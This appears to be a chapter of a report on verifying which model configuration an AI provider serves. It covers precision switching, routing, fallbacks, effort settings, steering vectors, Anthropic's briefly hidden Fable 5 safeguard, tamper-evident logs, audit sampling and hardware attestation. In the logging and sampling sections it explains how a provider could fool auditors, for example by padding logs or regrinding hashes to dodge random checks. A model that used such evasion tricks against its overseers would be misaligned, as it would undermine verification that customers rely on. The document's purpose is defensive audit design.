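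| Lee and colleagues | Nearly all layers, 16-bit or 8-bit floating point | Same as the 16-bit model alone | 8-bit mode 1.24 to 1.53 times as fast as 16-bit mode |
| Su and colleagues | Single layers, 16-bit or 4-bit | Up to twice the model's size in main memory | 1.6 to 1.83 times the throughput of 16-bit serving |

### Why a provider would switch at peak load

Demand changes faster than a provider can add machines. In a public record of requests to Microsoft's Azure service on May 10, 2024, Lee and colleagues found that the rate varied between 31 and 98 requests per second within one minute. Adding machines usually takes minutes or longer. To handle a surge, a provider can pay for machines that sit idle most of the day, let users wait, or lower the precision for a few seconds.

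Lee and colleagues replayed a scaled-down minute of this traffic on one chip. The server exceeded the target of 33 milliseconds per token for 19 seconds at 16 bits and for 8 seconds in FP8. A server that switched between the two did as well as FP8 while running at 16 bits over 68% of the time. The loss of quality is small: ordinary FP8 scored 0.2 to 0.84 percentage points lower than 16 bits in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models and three tests.

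Su and colleagues found a similar trade-off with 4-bit layers. In its more cautious setting, their server cut the wait for the first token, measured at the slowest 5% of requests, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.9, while quality fell by 0.11% to 2.18%. Running the whole model at 4 bits all the time lowered quality by 2.34% to 9.47%. These tests used 72-second stretches of traffic, so they provide little evidence of how often a real service would switch precision over a day.

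Long conversations create a similar pressure, because reading a larger cache leaves less time to read the weights. The server in *The Price of Precision* lowers the precision of the weights as the text grows. It exceeded its 60-millisecond limit on 1 of 1,536 steps, while a model fixed at 6 bits exceeded it on 18. However, the fixed model was faster on average and lost less quality, judging by how closely its predictions matched the 8-bit model's.

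These are research systems, and none of the papers shows a commercial provider switching precision under load. If a provider did, an auditor who sent short prompts when traffic was low could test the 16-bit model every time, while customers who sent long documents at busy hours got a lower-precision version. The auditor's results would be accurate for the requests tested but might not apply to those customers' requests.

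### What a precision label would have to say

Many companies host the same openly available models, and their versions differ. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and found differences in 14. It attributes these differences to quantization and to kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the chip. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K2, checked how other companies' versions of the model used external tools. Karvonen and colleagues report that some matched the reference only 61% to 72% of the time on coarse measures.

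Neither result proves that anyone broke a promise. A host that gives only the model's name has not declared a precision, and faulty software could explain poor tool use just as well as rounding. In 2025, Anthropic published details of the precisions used in its own service, but in a postmortem about a fault.

Even a label such as "FP8" would not be enough for a verifier, who would also need to know whether it applies to the weights, the activations and the cache, which layers are exceptions, and how the server chooses its step sizes. If the precision can change during service, the label also has to include the conditions for switching, and the provider has to record the precision used for each answer.

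### Harmless differences that look like rounding

Honest servers also produce slightly different numbers, because the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 back to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

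The order changes with the load because the server groups requests into batches, and a larger batch may use a different kernel that splits the sums differently. The results of mixture-of-experts models can also vary because each expert accepts only so many tokens at a time, so other customers' requests can fill one expert and push a token to another. Karvonen and colleagues cite work showing that special kernels remove much of this variation when the model, software and chip stay fixed, but large services often mix several types of chip.

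Quantization and reordered sums both appear to a verifier as small shifts in the logits. Suppose the two best tokens have logits of 5.02 and 5.00, and the server always picks the higher one. Raising the second logit by 0.03 changes the choice, whether the increase comes from rounded weights or from a busier server adding numbers in a different order. The rest of the answer can then differ completely, because the model continues from a different token.

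Over many answers, rounded weights can be distinguished from batching because rounding introduces the same errors into every request, while the effects of batching vary between requests. Larger changes take fewer answers to detect, and 4-bit weights are usually much easier to detect than 8-bit ones. Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect 8-bit weights. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than any of the losses from FP8 that Lee and colleagues measured.

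Before testing, a verifier therefore has to decide how much variation to accept. Karvonen and colleagues run the declared configuration on trusted machines and use the spread of results as the limit. For one mixture-of-experts model, allowing two types of Nvidia chip widened the spread so much that a small change in sampling temperature became hard to detect. A narrower limit would have made the change easier to detect, but also raised more false alarms about honest providers using the other chip.

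## Routing, fallback models, reasoning effort and steering

A provider can also change how the service handles a single request without changing the network or its precision. It can pass the request to a different model, limit how long the model reasons, add hidden instructions to the prompt, load an adapter, or add a steering vector (a list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction). The server can change any of these from one request to the next.

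### Sending a request to another model

A router is a program that reads each request and picks the model to answer it. Routers often use a classifier, a smaller model that gives each request a score, such as the probability that it concerns hacking. If the score exceeds a threshold, the server blocks the request or passes it to another model.

False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 3 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous, and the classifier catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 103 of every 10,000 requests, and about 100 of those will be harmless. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous requests through.

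OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a router that chooses between fast chat models and slower reasoning models based on the conversation's context. It also announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that this switch applies to one message at a time and that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. The Decoder points out that users get no notice when the switch happens. Asking is also a weak check, because a language model can't inspect the server, and its answer can draw only on its training or its prompt.

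Routing can depend on how much a customer has used a model as well as on the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*, users could at one point send up to 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking, after which ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model, GPT-5 Thinking mini. A user over the limit could therefore get a weaker configuration than another user who sent the same prompt.

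OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar switching for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, when the company's systems suspected misuse for hacking. The checks applied to whole accounts, although OpenAI planned to apply most of them to individual requests instead. At first only a test version of the command-line program notified users of the rerouting, and OpenAI promised the same notice in its other programs within days. An auditor with an unflagged account would have tested the full model while flagged customers got a different one. For its newer models, OpenAI says it may temporarily cut off an organization's access through the API. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy", which is harsher on the customer but can't be mistaken for the model's answer.

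### Reasoning effort

A model takes longer to answer when it writes more reasoning tokens first. At 50 tokens per second, 10,000 reasoning tokens take 200 seconds and 2,000 take 40. A provider can cap the number of reasoning tokens or pass the model an effort level, such as "medium" or "high", that the model has learned to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how much to reason about each task instead of using a fixed budget.

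More reasoning usually helps, but not always. On Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than at maximum effort.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, one of the three changes behind that spring's complaints. Users had complained that Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In its post-mortem, Anthropic says that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results in internal tests, with much less delay on most tasks. The company explained the reason for the change in a dialog inside the program.

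Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Although the change was announced and users could undo it with one command, most stayed on medium, the weaker setting, even after Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible effort selector. The company reversed the change on April 7. In mid-April, according to Fortune, Pro subscribers who used the desktop version of Claude or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, could not change the default.

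Claude Code sends the effort level to Anthropic's API with each request, so a technically skilled user could check which value their computer sent, but not whether the server applied it. The length of the reasoning gives a hint, but with adaptive thinking it varies between tasks at the same effort level. A user would have to compare many similar requests to notice that someone had lowered the setting.

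### Prompts, adapters and steering vectors

Changing the prompt is the simplest of the remaining switches. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested its prompt changes for several weeks and found no loss of quality. The 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run after the complaints. A server can add a line like this to only some requests.

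A provider can also train an adapter that makes the model worse at one subject and apply it only to requests that a classifier flags. Low-rank adapters are the best-known form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole network.

Steering needs no such training. To make a steering vector, a developer runs the model on two sets of texts, one with some property and one without it. At a chosen layer, the developer averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the vector v. While the model is answering, the server changes the activations h at that layer to

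h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the average is (3, 1) for texts with the property and (1, 2) for texts without it, then v = (2, −1). A token with activations (2, 1.5) lies halfway between the averages. With α = −0.5, its activations become (1, 2), the average for texts without the property. The later layers then work with the changed numbers. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

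For a model with 8,000 numbers per token, the steering vector takes up 16 KB at 16 bits per number. Applying it at one layer requires 8,000 additions per token, far too few to cause a delay that a user would notice. Steering doesn't change the weight file. A verifier with access to token probabilities might find a shift in them that the declared configuration doesn't explain, but only by testing the kind of request that triggers the steering.

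### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden safeguard

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In its system card, Anthropic describes them as "two configurations" with the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners that defend critical software. Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of frontier (most advanced) language models.

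Most of these classifiers triggered a visible fallback. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request about hacking or biology went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback model.

Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports the company's early estimate that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any fallback. The share depends heavily on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8, which finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, between Mythos 5 at 88% and Opus 4.8 at 82.7%. Some fallbacks were obvious false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade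 the day after the release.

Anthropic at first treated requests about frontier model development differently. The current system card no longer contains the original passage, but Willison (2026) quotes it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", rather than hand the request to another model. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The targets included work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems, and AI chip design.

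Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could be large. If every organization sent the same amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30% of those organizations' requests. The true share is probably lower, because companies that build models are likely to be heavy users.

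The passage did not specify which of the three methods Anthropic was using, and the revised card says only that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, along with what the company calls apparent distress in the model. It reports that the launched version did not increase this apparent distress. A clumsy intervention may therefore be visible in the model's reasoning, while a well-tuned one just produces a weaker answer.

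Some press coverage described a different mechanism. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting, and said the model's documentation did not mention the restriction. The original passage contradicts both accounts. A check of which weights the server had loaded could have detected a swapped model, but it would have missed a steering vector or a changed prompt applied to Fable 5.

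### Why Anthropic hid it, and why it stopped

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without similar safeguards, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. In a later statement to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company also cited national security, giving the example of a foreign adversary using Claude to optimize its own AI chips.

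Anthropic gave a separate reason for keeping the safeguard hidden, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

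The provider has a technical reason to withhold the notice. An attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt has failed and can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. To stop this, the provider has to flag a wide range of similar requests, including many harmless ones. Without the notice, the attacker has to judge whether an answer is worse than it could have been, which is much harder, so the provider can keep the filter narrow.

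But honest users lose the same information. For example, a researcher who asks Fable 5 to program two training methods might get weak code for one of them and conclude that the method doesn't work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours and included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Understanding AI reports fears that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

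Users also had no way of knowing when the safeguard had affected them, so they couldn't report false positives. Anthropic's claim that there were very few may have been true, but the people best placed to contradict it couldn't do so. This seems to be the strongest argument against the policy, because it applies even if Anthropic should restrict this kind of work.

Late on June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that flagged requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". The system card's changelog records the new behavior on June 11.

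After the reversal, Anthropic disclosed the restriction but kept it in place. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Disclosure also doesn't resolve an earlier objection from Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others.

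Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so any increase may have been temporary. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* still lists frontier model development as a reason for refusal, but includes it among the categories with low volumes of false positives as of September. Anthropic measured this itself, and the volume could be low simply because few requests concern the subject. For cybersecurity, Anthropic says that the safeguards of Fable 5.1, released in September, cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

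### What the user can see

When a fallback occurs, Anthropic's API now identifies the model that produced the answer, marks where one model took over from another, and lists each attempt in a usage record. If the classifier flags an answer while it is being streamed, or sent piece by piece, the fallback model can continue from the text already written, so one answer can contain text from both models.

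Later turns are easier to misread. After a fallback, the API stores which model answered for about an hour and can send the rest of the conversation straight to that model. Those turns carry no takeover marker because no model refused during them. A developer who checks only for the marker will wrongly attribute them to Fable 5, even though the model name and the usage record are correct.

The fallback model can also vary. Developers can name their own or let Anthropic choose one based on the reason for the refusal. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted fallbacks for Fable 5. Testers have to decide whether to include fallback models in their tests. Inspect, the evaluation tool of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets them name the fallback models or record the refusals as they are.

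| Switch | Example | Main weights | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | ChatGPT's handling of sensitive conversations | Those of another model | No notice; ChatGPT names the model if asked |
| Safety fallback | Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 | Those of another model | A notice in the apps; the model's name in the API response |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Code, March 2026 | Unchanged | A dialog and a selector; shorter reasoning |
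| Changed prompt | Claude Code, April 2026 | Unchanged | Shorter answers |
| Hidden prompt, adapter or steering vector | Fable 5's original safeguard | Unchanged, unless the provider merges the adapter | A possibly weaker answer |

Everything in the last column except the answer depends on the provider reporting honestly. With Fable 5's original safeguard, users would have had only the answer, with no label to show that it was affected. If the safeguard triggered on 0.03% of requests, an auditor sending randomly chosen requests would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering it even once. Requests about pretraining pipelines would have triggered it far more often. But to show that the answers were worse than the model could produce, the auditor would have needed access to the same model without the safeguard, Mythos 5, which only Anthropic and its vetted partners had.

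## Labels, logs and sampling from them

Most of what customers know about a configuration comes from a few labels that the provider attaches to each response. A provider can also keep a much fuller log of every request, and an auditor can check a random sample of its entries.

### What a response reveals

The basic label is the model name. Developers can often request a pinned version, whose name refers to one fixed release, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview from November 2023. Pinning protects a customer from a new release but not from changes in how the provider runs the old one. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) cites a warning by Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues that providers alter the serving software while the pinned name stays the same. Panin runs an AI hardware company and wants readers to host their own models, but the faults described below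 show that the warning is reasonable.

Anthropic's API responses include the name of the model that answered, but if a fallback model takes over partway through a streamed response, the name in the opening message is out of date. Anthropic says the program must then read the name from the takeover marker or from the usage record at the end. Developers can also give each fallback model its own reasoning settings, so a fallback may change the reasoning effort as well as the model. The sample responses in the documentation have no field for precision, effort or system prompt.

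Some providers add a backend fingerprint, a short string that stands for the software and settings behind the API. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced one called `system_fingerprint` and explained that outputs may differ when its value changes. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on Azure, tells developers to use the field to monitor backend changes. Schmalbach points out that a new value doesn't reveal what changed. The provider may also leave the field empty.

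A fingerprint can guarantee little, as the *fingerprint* page in the documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, shows. By default, the string contains the program's version, how the operator has split the model across chips, and the first eight characters of a hash of the settings, which include the model's identity and its quantization. The program computes the string once, when the server starts, and attaches it to every response. In the 32-configuration example, the fingerprint could distinguish a 16-bit server from an 8-bit one, but would not show a module that the server switches on for a single request. The operator can also replace the string with any text.

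Developers can save all these labels in their own logs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines standard field names for AI calls, including separate ones for the requested model and the model that answered. These names make logs from different providers easier to compare, but they can't add information that a provider left out.

Ordinary monitoring won't show which configuration is running either. According to techtrenches.dev, the server still returns a success code when a model's answers get worse, so the customer's software records a normal response.

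### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of some answers, although none caused a different model to run under the same name.

The earliest was the routing error that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. Anthropic reports that about 30% of Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own platform and 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A log that records only "Sonnet 4" would therefore combine requests from three platforms with very different rates of misrouting.

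On August 25, Anthropic also misconfigured some of its TPU servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues attribute these stray characters to the bug that dropped the most likely token, but Anthropic describes the misconfiguration and that bug as separate faults.

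The dropped-token bug was the hardest to find. The servers used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem. In late August, Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Whether the bug appeared then depended on the batch size, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

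Better logs would have helped with the first two faults. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. If it had logged the server group and software version for each answer, engineers could have sorted the bad answers by these fields and seen where they clustered. The dropped-token bug would have been harder to find this way, because every recorded setting could have been correct while the chip still computed the wrong result.

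Public incident reports are also approximate. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, lists it as resolved on September 17, but according to the postmortem, the routing fix reached all of Bedrock by September 18.

### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so any company can serve them under the same name. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the results as inconsistent across vendors and offers a public test. The test focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to have other software run a search or some code. EvalScope's adaptation, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends Moonshot's prompts to a vendor and checks the tool calls, and why each response ended, against stored results from Moonshot's own API.

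vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such gap to its causes. In 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's API produced 1,286 successful tool calls and no formatting errors. The published model, running on vLLM, produced 218. The post identifies three causes:

- vLLM discarded a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it.
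- It converted empty messages into a different data format, which then appeared in the prompt as stray code.
- It rejected valid tool calls if their identifiers differed slightly from the expected format.

After the fixes, successful calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. More than 300 calls still failed the format check, partly because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the "Enforcer", which vLLM lacked.

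All these problems were outside the weights, so a vendor could have published the correct weight hash and precision and still offered a much worse service. The comparison is not quite fair to vendors, because the reference includes software that is not part of the published model. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells access to the official API.

A later check found that the problem persisted. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering. Tests of various vendors also found subtler differences from the official API, and Moonshot calls these differences "widespread". The announcement gives benchmark scores only for Moonshot's own service, so it doesn't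 show how large the differences are.

The new test suite includes long mathematics problems because short ones can miss quantization damage and cache errors. The full suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours. A vendor can run this before launching a model, but probably not after every software update. A vendor could also pass the tests and change its configuration the next day.

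### What a sufficient log entry contains

These incidents suggest what a log has to record for each request. In the 32-configuration example, the provider promised a customer 16-bit precision with the cybersecurity module off. An entry for one of this customer's requests could look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the log needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the 16-bit file | Identifies the file the server loaded |
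| Modules | Virology 1, cybersecurity 0, nuclear physics 0, Lisp 0, in all layers | All 16 module settings share one weight hash |
| Precision | Weights, activations and cache at 16 bits | The server may round weights after loading them |
| Reasoning effort | High; 2,140 reasoning tokens | The default can change under the same model name |
| Adapter | None | An adapter changes the model's behavior without changing the main file |
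| Safeguards and routing | Classifier version 12, not triggered; no steering vector; no fallback | Any of these can weaken a single answer |
| Software and hardware | Versions of the server program and prompt template; chip type; server group | Most of the faults at Anthropic and on vLLM were here |
| Time | Start and end of the answer | Links the answer to software updates and busy periods |
| Request | Hash of the user's text; hash of the tokens the model received | The two can differ, as they did with Kimi K2 |
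| Response | Hash of the text sent to the user | Ties the entry to one answer |

If the precision or the model changes partway through an answer, the log entry needs separate settings for each part. The server should also record the settings it used rather than copy them from a deployment plan. Copied settings will be wrong whenever the server departs from the plan, which is when the provider most needs an accurate log.

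Such an entry might be a kilobyte, so ten million requests a day would produce about 10 GB of logs. Hashes let the provider keep this record without storing conversations. But anyone can hash a likely message, such as "yes", and look for a match in the log. The provider can prevent this by adding a random string to each message before hashing it, and giving that string only to the user.

### Preventing later edits

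A provider that keeps its own log can rewrite it before an audit. A hash chain makes this detectable. The provider computes a value for each entry rᵢ from the entry itself and the previous value:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 500, h₅₀₀ changes, and so does every later value. The provider could recompute them all, so the chain is useful only if somebody else already holds one of the later values. For example, if the provider publishes the latest value every hour, it cannot change any entry made before the latest publication without contradicting the published value.

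A chain is slow to check, because a verifier who holds only the latest value needs every later entry to confirm an early one. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, is faster. The provider hashes each entry, then hashes these values in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, the root is

H(H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)))

To prove that C is in the log, the provider sends C, H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier computes the root from these and compares it with the published one. For a log with a million entries, the proof requires only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

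The provider could still show one root to the auditor and another to customers, each for a different version of the log. Everyone therefore has to get the root from the same public place, or compare the roots they received.

Neither structure ensures that an entry is true. If the server writes "cybersecurity 0" while the module is on, the tree preserves the false entry just as it would a true one. Both structures still help, because the provider has to commit to a false entry before it knows whether anyone will check it.

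### Signed receipts for missing requests

A provider can also leave a request out of the log. Users can expose this if they get a signed receipt from the provider with each answer. The receipt contains the hash of the log entry and a deadline for adding the entry to the log. After the deadline, the user asks for the hashes that connect the entry to the published root. If the provider can't supply them, the user has proof that it broke its promise. A dishonest user can't fake this proof without the provider's secret key.

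Only a few users need to check. If a provider omits 500 requests from the log and each affected user has an independent 1% chance of checking, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. The calculation fails if the provider can guess who checks and omits only other people's requests. A separate organization could collect receipts from many users, which would make such guesses harder.

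A receipt proves only what the provider claimed its server did. Secure hardware could sign the receipts instead and tie them to particular software.

Receipts also don't reveal entries for requests that nobody sent. A provider might add these so that false entries make up a smaller share of the log and an audit is less likely to find them. To detect this, the auditor can compare the log's totals with customers' bills. Anthropic's usage record suits this comparison because it lists the tokens for each attempt and is the basis for billing.

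### How many entries to check

An auditor can't investigate millions of entries but can learn a lot from a few hundred. Suppose a fraction f of the entries is false. A randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − f, and n independent choices are all true with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one false entry is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, P is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f). This is roughly 3/f when P = 95% and f is small.

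| False entries | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | 15,349 |

The size of the log does not appear in the formula. An auditor who never picks the same entry twice does slightly better, but the difference matters only in small logs. If 10 of 1,000 entries are false, an auditor who picks 300 different entries has a 97% chance of finding at least one false entry.

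If the auditor finds no false entries in 300 checks, that is strong evidence only that false entries make up less than about 1% of the log. In a service with a million requests a day, nearly 10,000 answers a day could still come from the wrong configuration.

Anthropic's routing error shows how much the chance of detection depends on the error rate. Suppose each log entry named the intended server group, and a check could always tell when a request had gone elsewhere. At the initial rate of 0.8%, 300 checks would have had a 91% chance of finding the error. At Bedrock's peak rate of 0.18%, the chance would have been 42%, and on Vertex AI the chance would have been at most 0.12%. An auditor who suspects that errors cluster in certain hours, platforms or customer groups should sample each of these separately, because one sample from the whole log could easily miss a small cluster.

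The formula assumes that the auditor chooses entries at random, only after the provider has fixed the log by publishing its root. If the provider knows the choice in advance, it can make sure those entries are true. Deriving the choice from the root alone is also unsafe, because the provider could keep altering a harmless detail, such as a timestamp, and recomputing the root until the choice misses every false entry. With f = 1% and n = 300, this takes about 20 attempts on average. The auditor therefore needs a source of randomness that the provider can't predict or influence, such as a public lottery draw held after the root is published.

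The formula also assumes that each check gives the right answer. If a check recognizes only half of the false entries, f becomes f/2, and the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Padding the log to twice its length has the same effect. Checks can also flag true entries by mistake. If they flag 1% of true entries, an honest provider will have about three flagged entries in a sample of 300, so a single flag does not show that an entry is false.

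An auditor can't conclusively verify an entry from the log alone, because a false entry can be consistent with all the others. The auditor needs independent evidence about the sampled request, for example from rerunning it on a trusted copy of the model.

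## Hardware attestation

A log entry is only as reliable as the software that writes it, and hardware attestation gives a verifier evidence about that software. It uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change by ordinary means. The processor signs a report on what it has loaded there, and a customer can check the report before sending any text.

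Most companies that offer attested AI services sell them as a way to keep data private. Proving which model is running is a secondary use, which many services support only partially.

### How a client checks a server

Attestation takes four steps:

1. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The resulting hash is called the measurement.
2. The client sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
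3. The processor puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to a secret fixed in the chip during manufacture.
4. The client checks the report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for the last step. The signature has to trace back to the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement has to match a value the client trusts, and the nonce has to be the one the client sent. Without the nonce check, a provider could save a report while running the promised software, install something else, and keep sending the old report.

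A provider could also forward the nonce to a correctly configured machine and answer the client's request from a different one. *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for AI company Cohere's encrypted hosting service, explains how to prevent this. Software inside the protected area creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key there, and has the processor include the public key in the signed report. The client encrypts its request with the public key, so only software inside that protected area can read it.

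On AMD processors, a program on the customer's side sends the nonce and examines the evidence. On Intel processors, Intel's verification service does this and issues a token valid for a few minutes. Cohere's app also displays a green shield, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns that the shield does not prove which environment served a particular request.

### The graphics processor's own report

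The report described so far comes from the machine's main processor, but a large language model does nearly all its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). A client therefore needs evidence about both. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each of the company's recent data-center GPUs has a private signing key that is fused in during manufacture and can't be read by software. Nvidia's verification service compares the GPU's signed report with reference values. Cohere combines this result with the main processor's evidence and calls this composite attestation.

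The GPU's evidence confirms that the chip is genuine, that its protected mode is active and its debugging mode is off, and that it runs approved firmware and drivers. None of this identifies the model, so the evidence about weights and settings has to come from the main processor.

Customers don't always have to check the two reports separately. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the inference service checks its own GPU. The main processor measures the code that runs this check, so a customer who trusts the measured code can rely on the result.

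Nvidia advertises up to 98% of the speed possible without protection. In its own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

### What the registers record

A server loads its software in stages, so the processor keeps several measurements in separate registers, which are small storage areas that ordinary software can't overwrite. Cohere's documentation lists five for Intel processors.

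| Register | What it covers |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual firmware that starts the protected machine |
| RTMR0 | The firmware and its configuration |
| RTMR1 and RTMR2 | The operating system and its startup settings |
| RTMR3 | Measurements specific to the workload, such as the inference software and its configuration |

On AMD machines, Cohere uses a different set of registers for the same purpose. One of them covers the kernel command line, a list of settings that the core of the operating system receives at startup. Any hash that a provider puts in this list becomes part of the attested evidence.

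### Weights that arrive after startup

The launch measurement covers the software that starts the machine. The weights are usually too large to include, so the inference program reads them from a disk later. A provider could therefore pass attestation with the promised software and then load a different model.

Tinfoil (2026), in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, describes a way to close this gap. The company, which sells attested inference, publishes a tool called Modelwrap that works in three stages:

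- It splits the weight files into blocks of 4 KB and builds a hash tree over them, with a root hash of 32 bytes.
- The provider puts the root hash in the kernel command line, so the launch measurement covers it.
- Whenever the inference program reads a block from the disk, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the root. If they don't match, the program gets an error instead of the data.

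The attested machine can load only weights that match the root, even though it reads them after the processor makes its measurement. The inference program needs no changes.

The vendor, Tinfoil, measured the overhead itself. The hash tree adds about 0.8% to storage, or about 1.1 GB for a 140 GB model, which is consistent with storing a 32-byte hash for each 4,096-byte block. Reading the weights from a fast disk for the first time takes about 80% longer, but the check adds no overhead once the weights are in the GPU's memory. Preparing the 554 GB Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, which the provider has to do only once per version.

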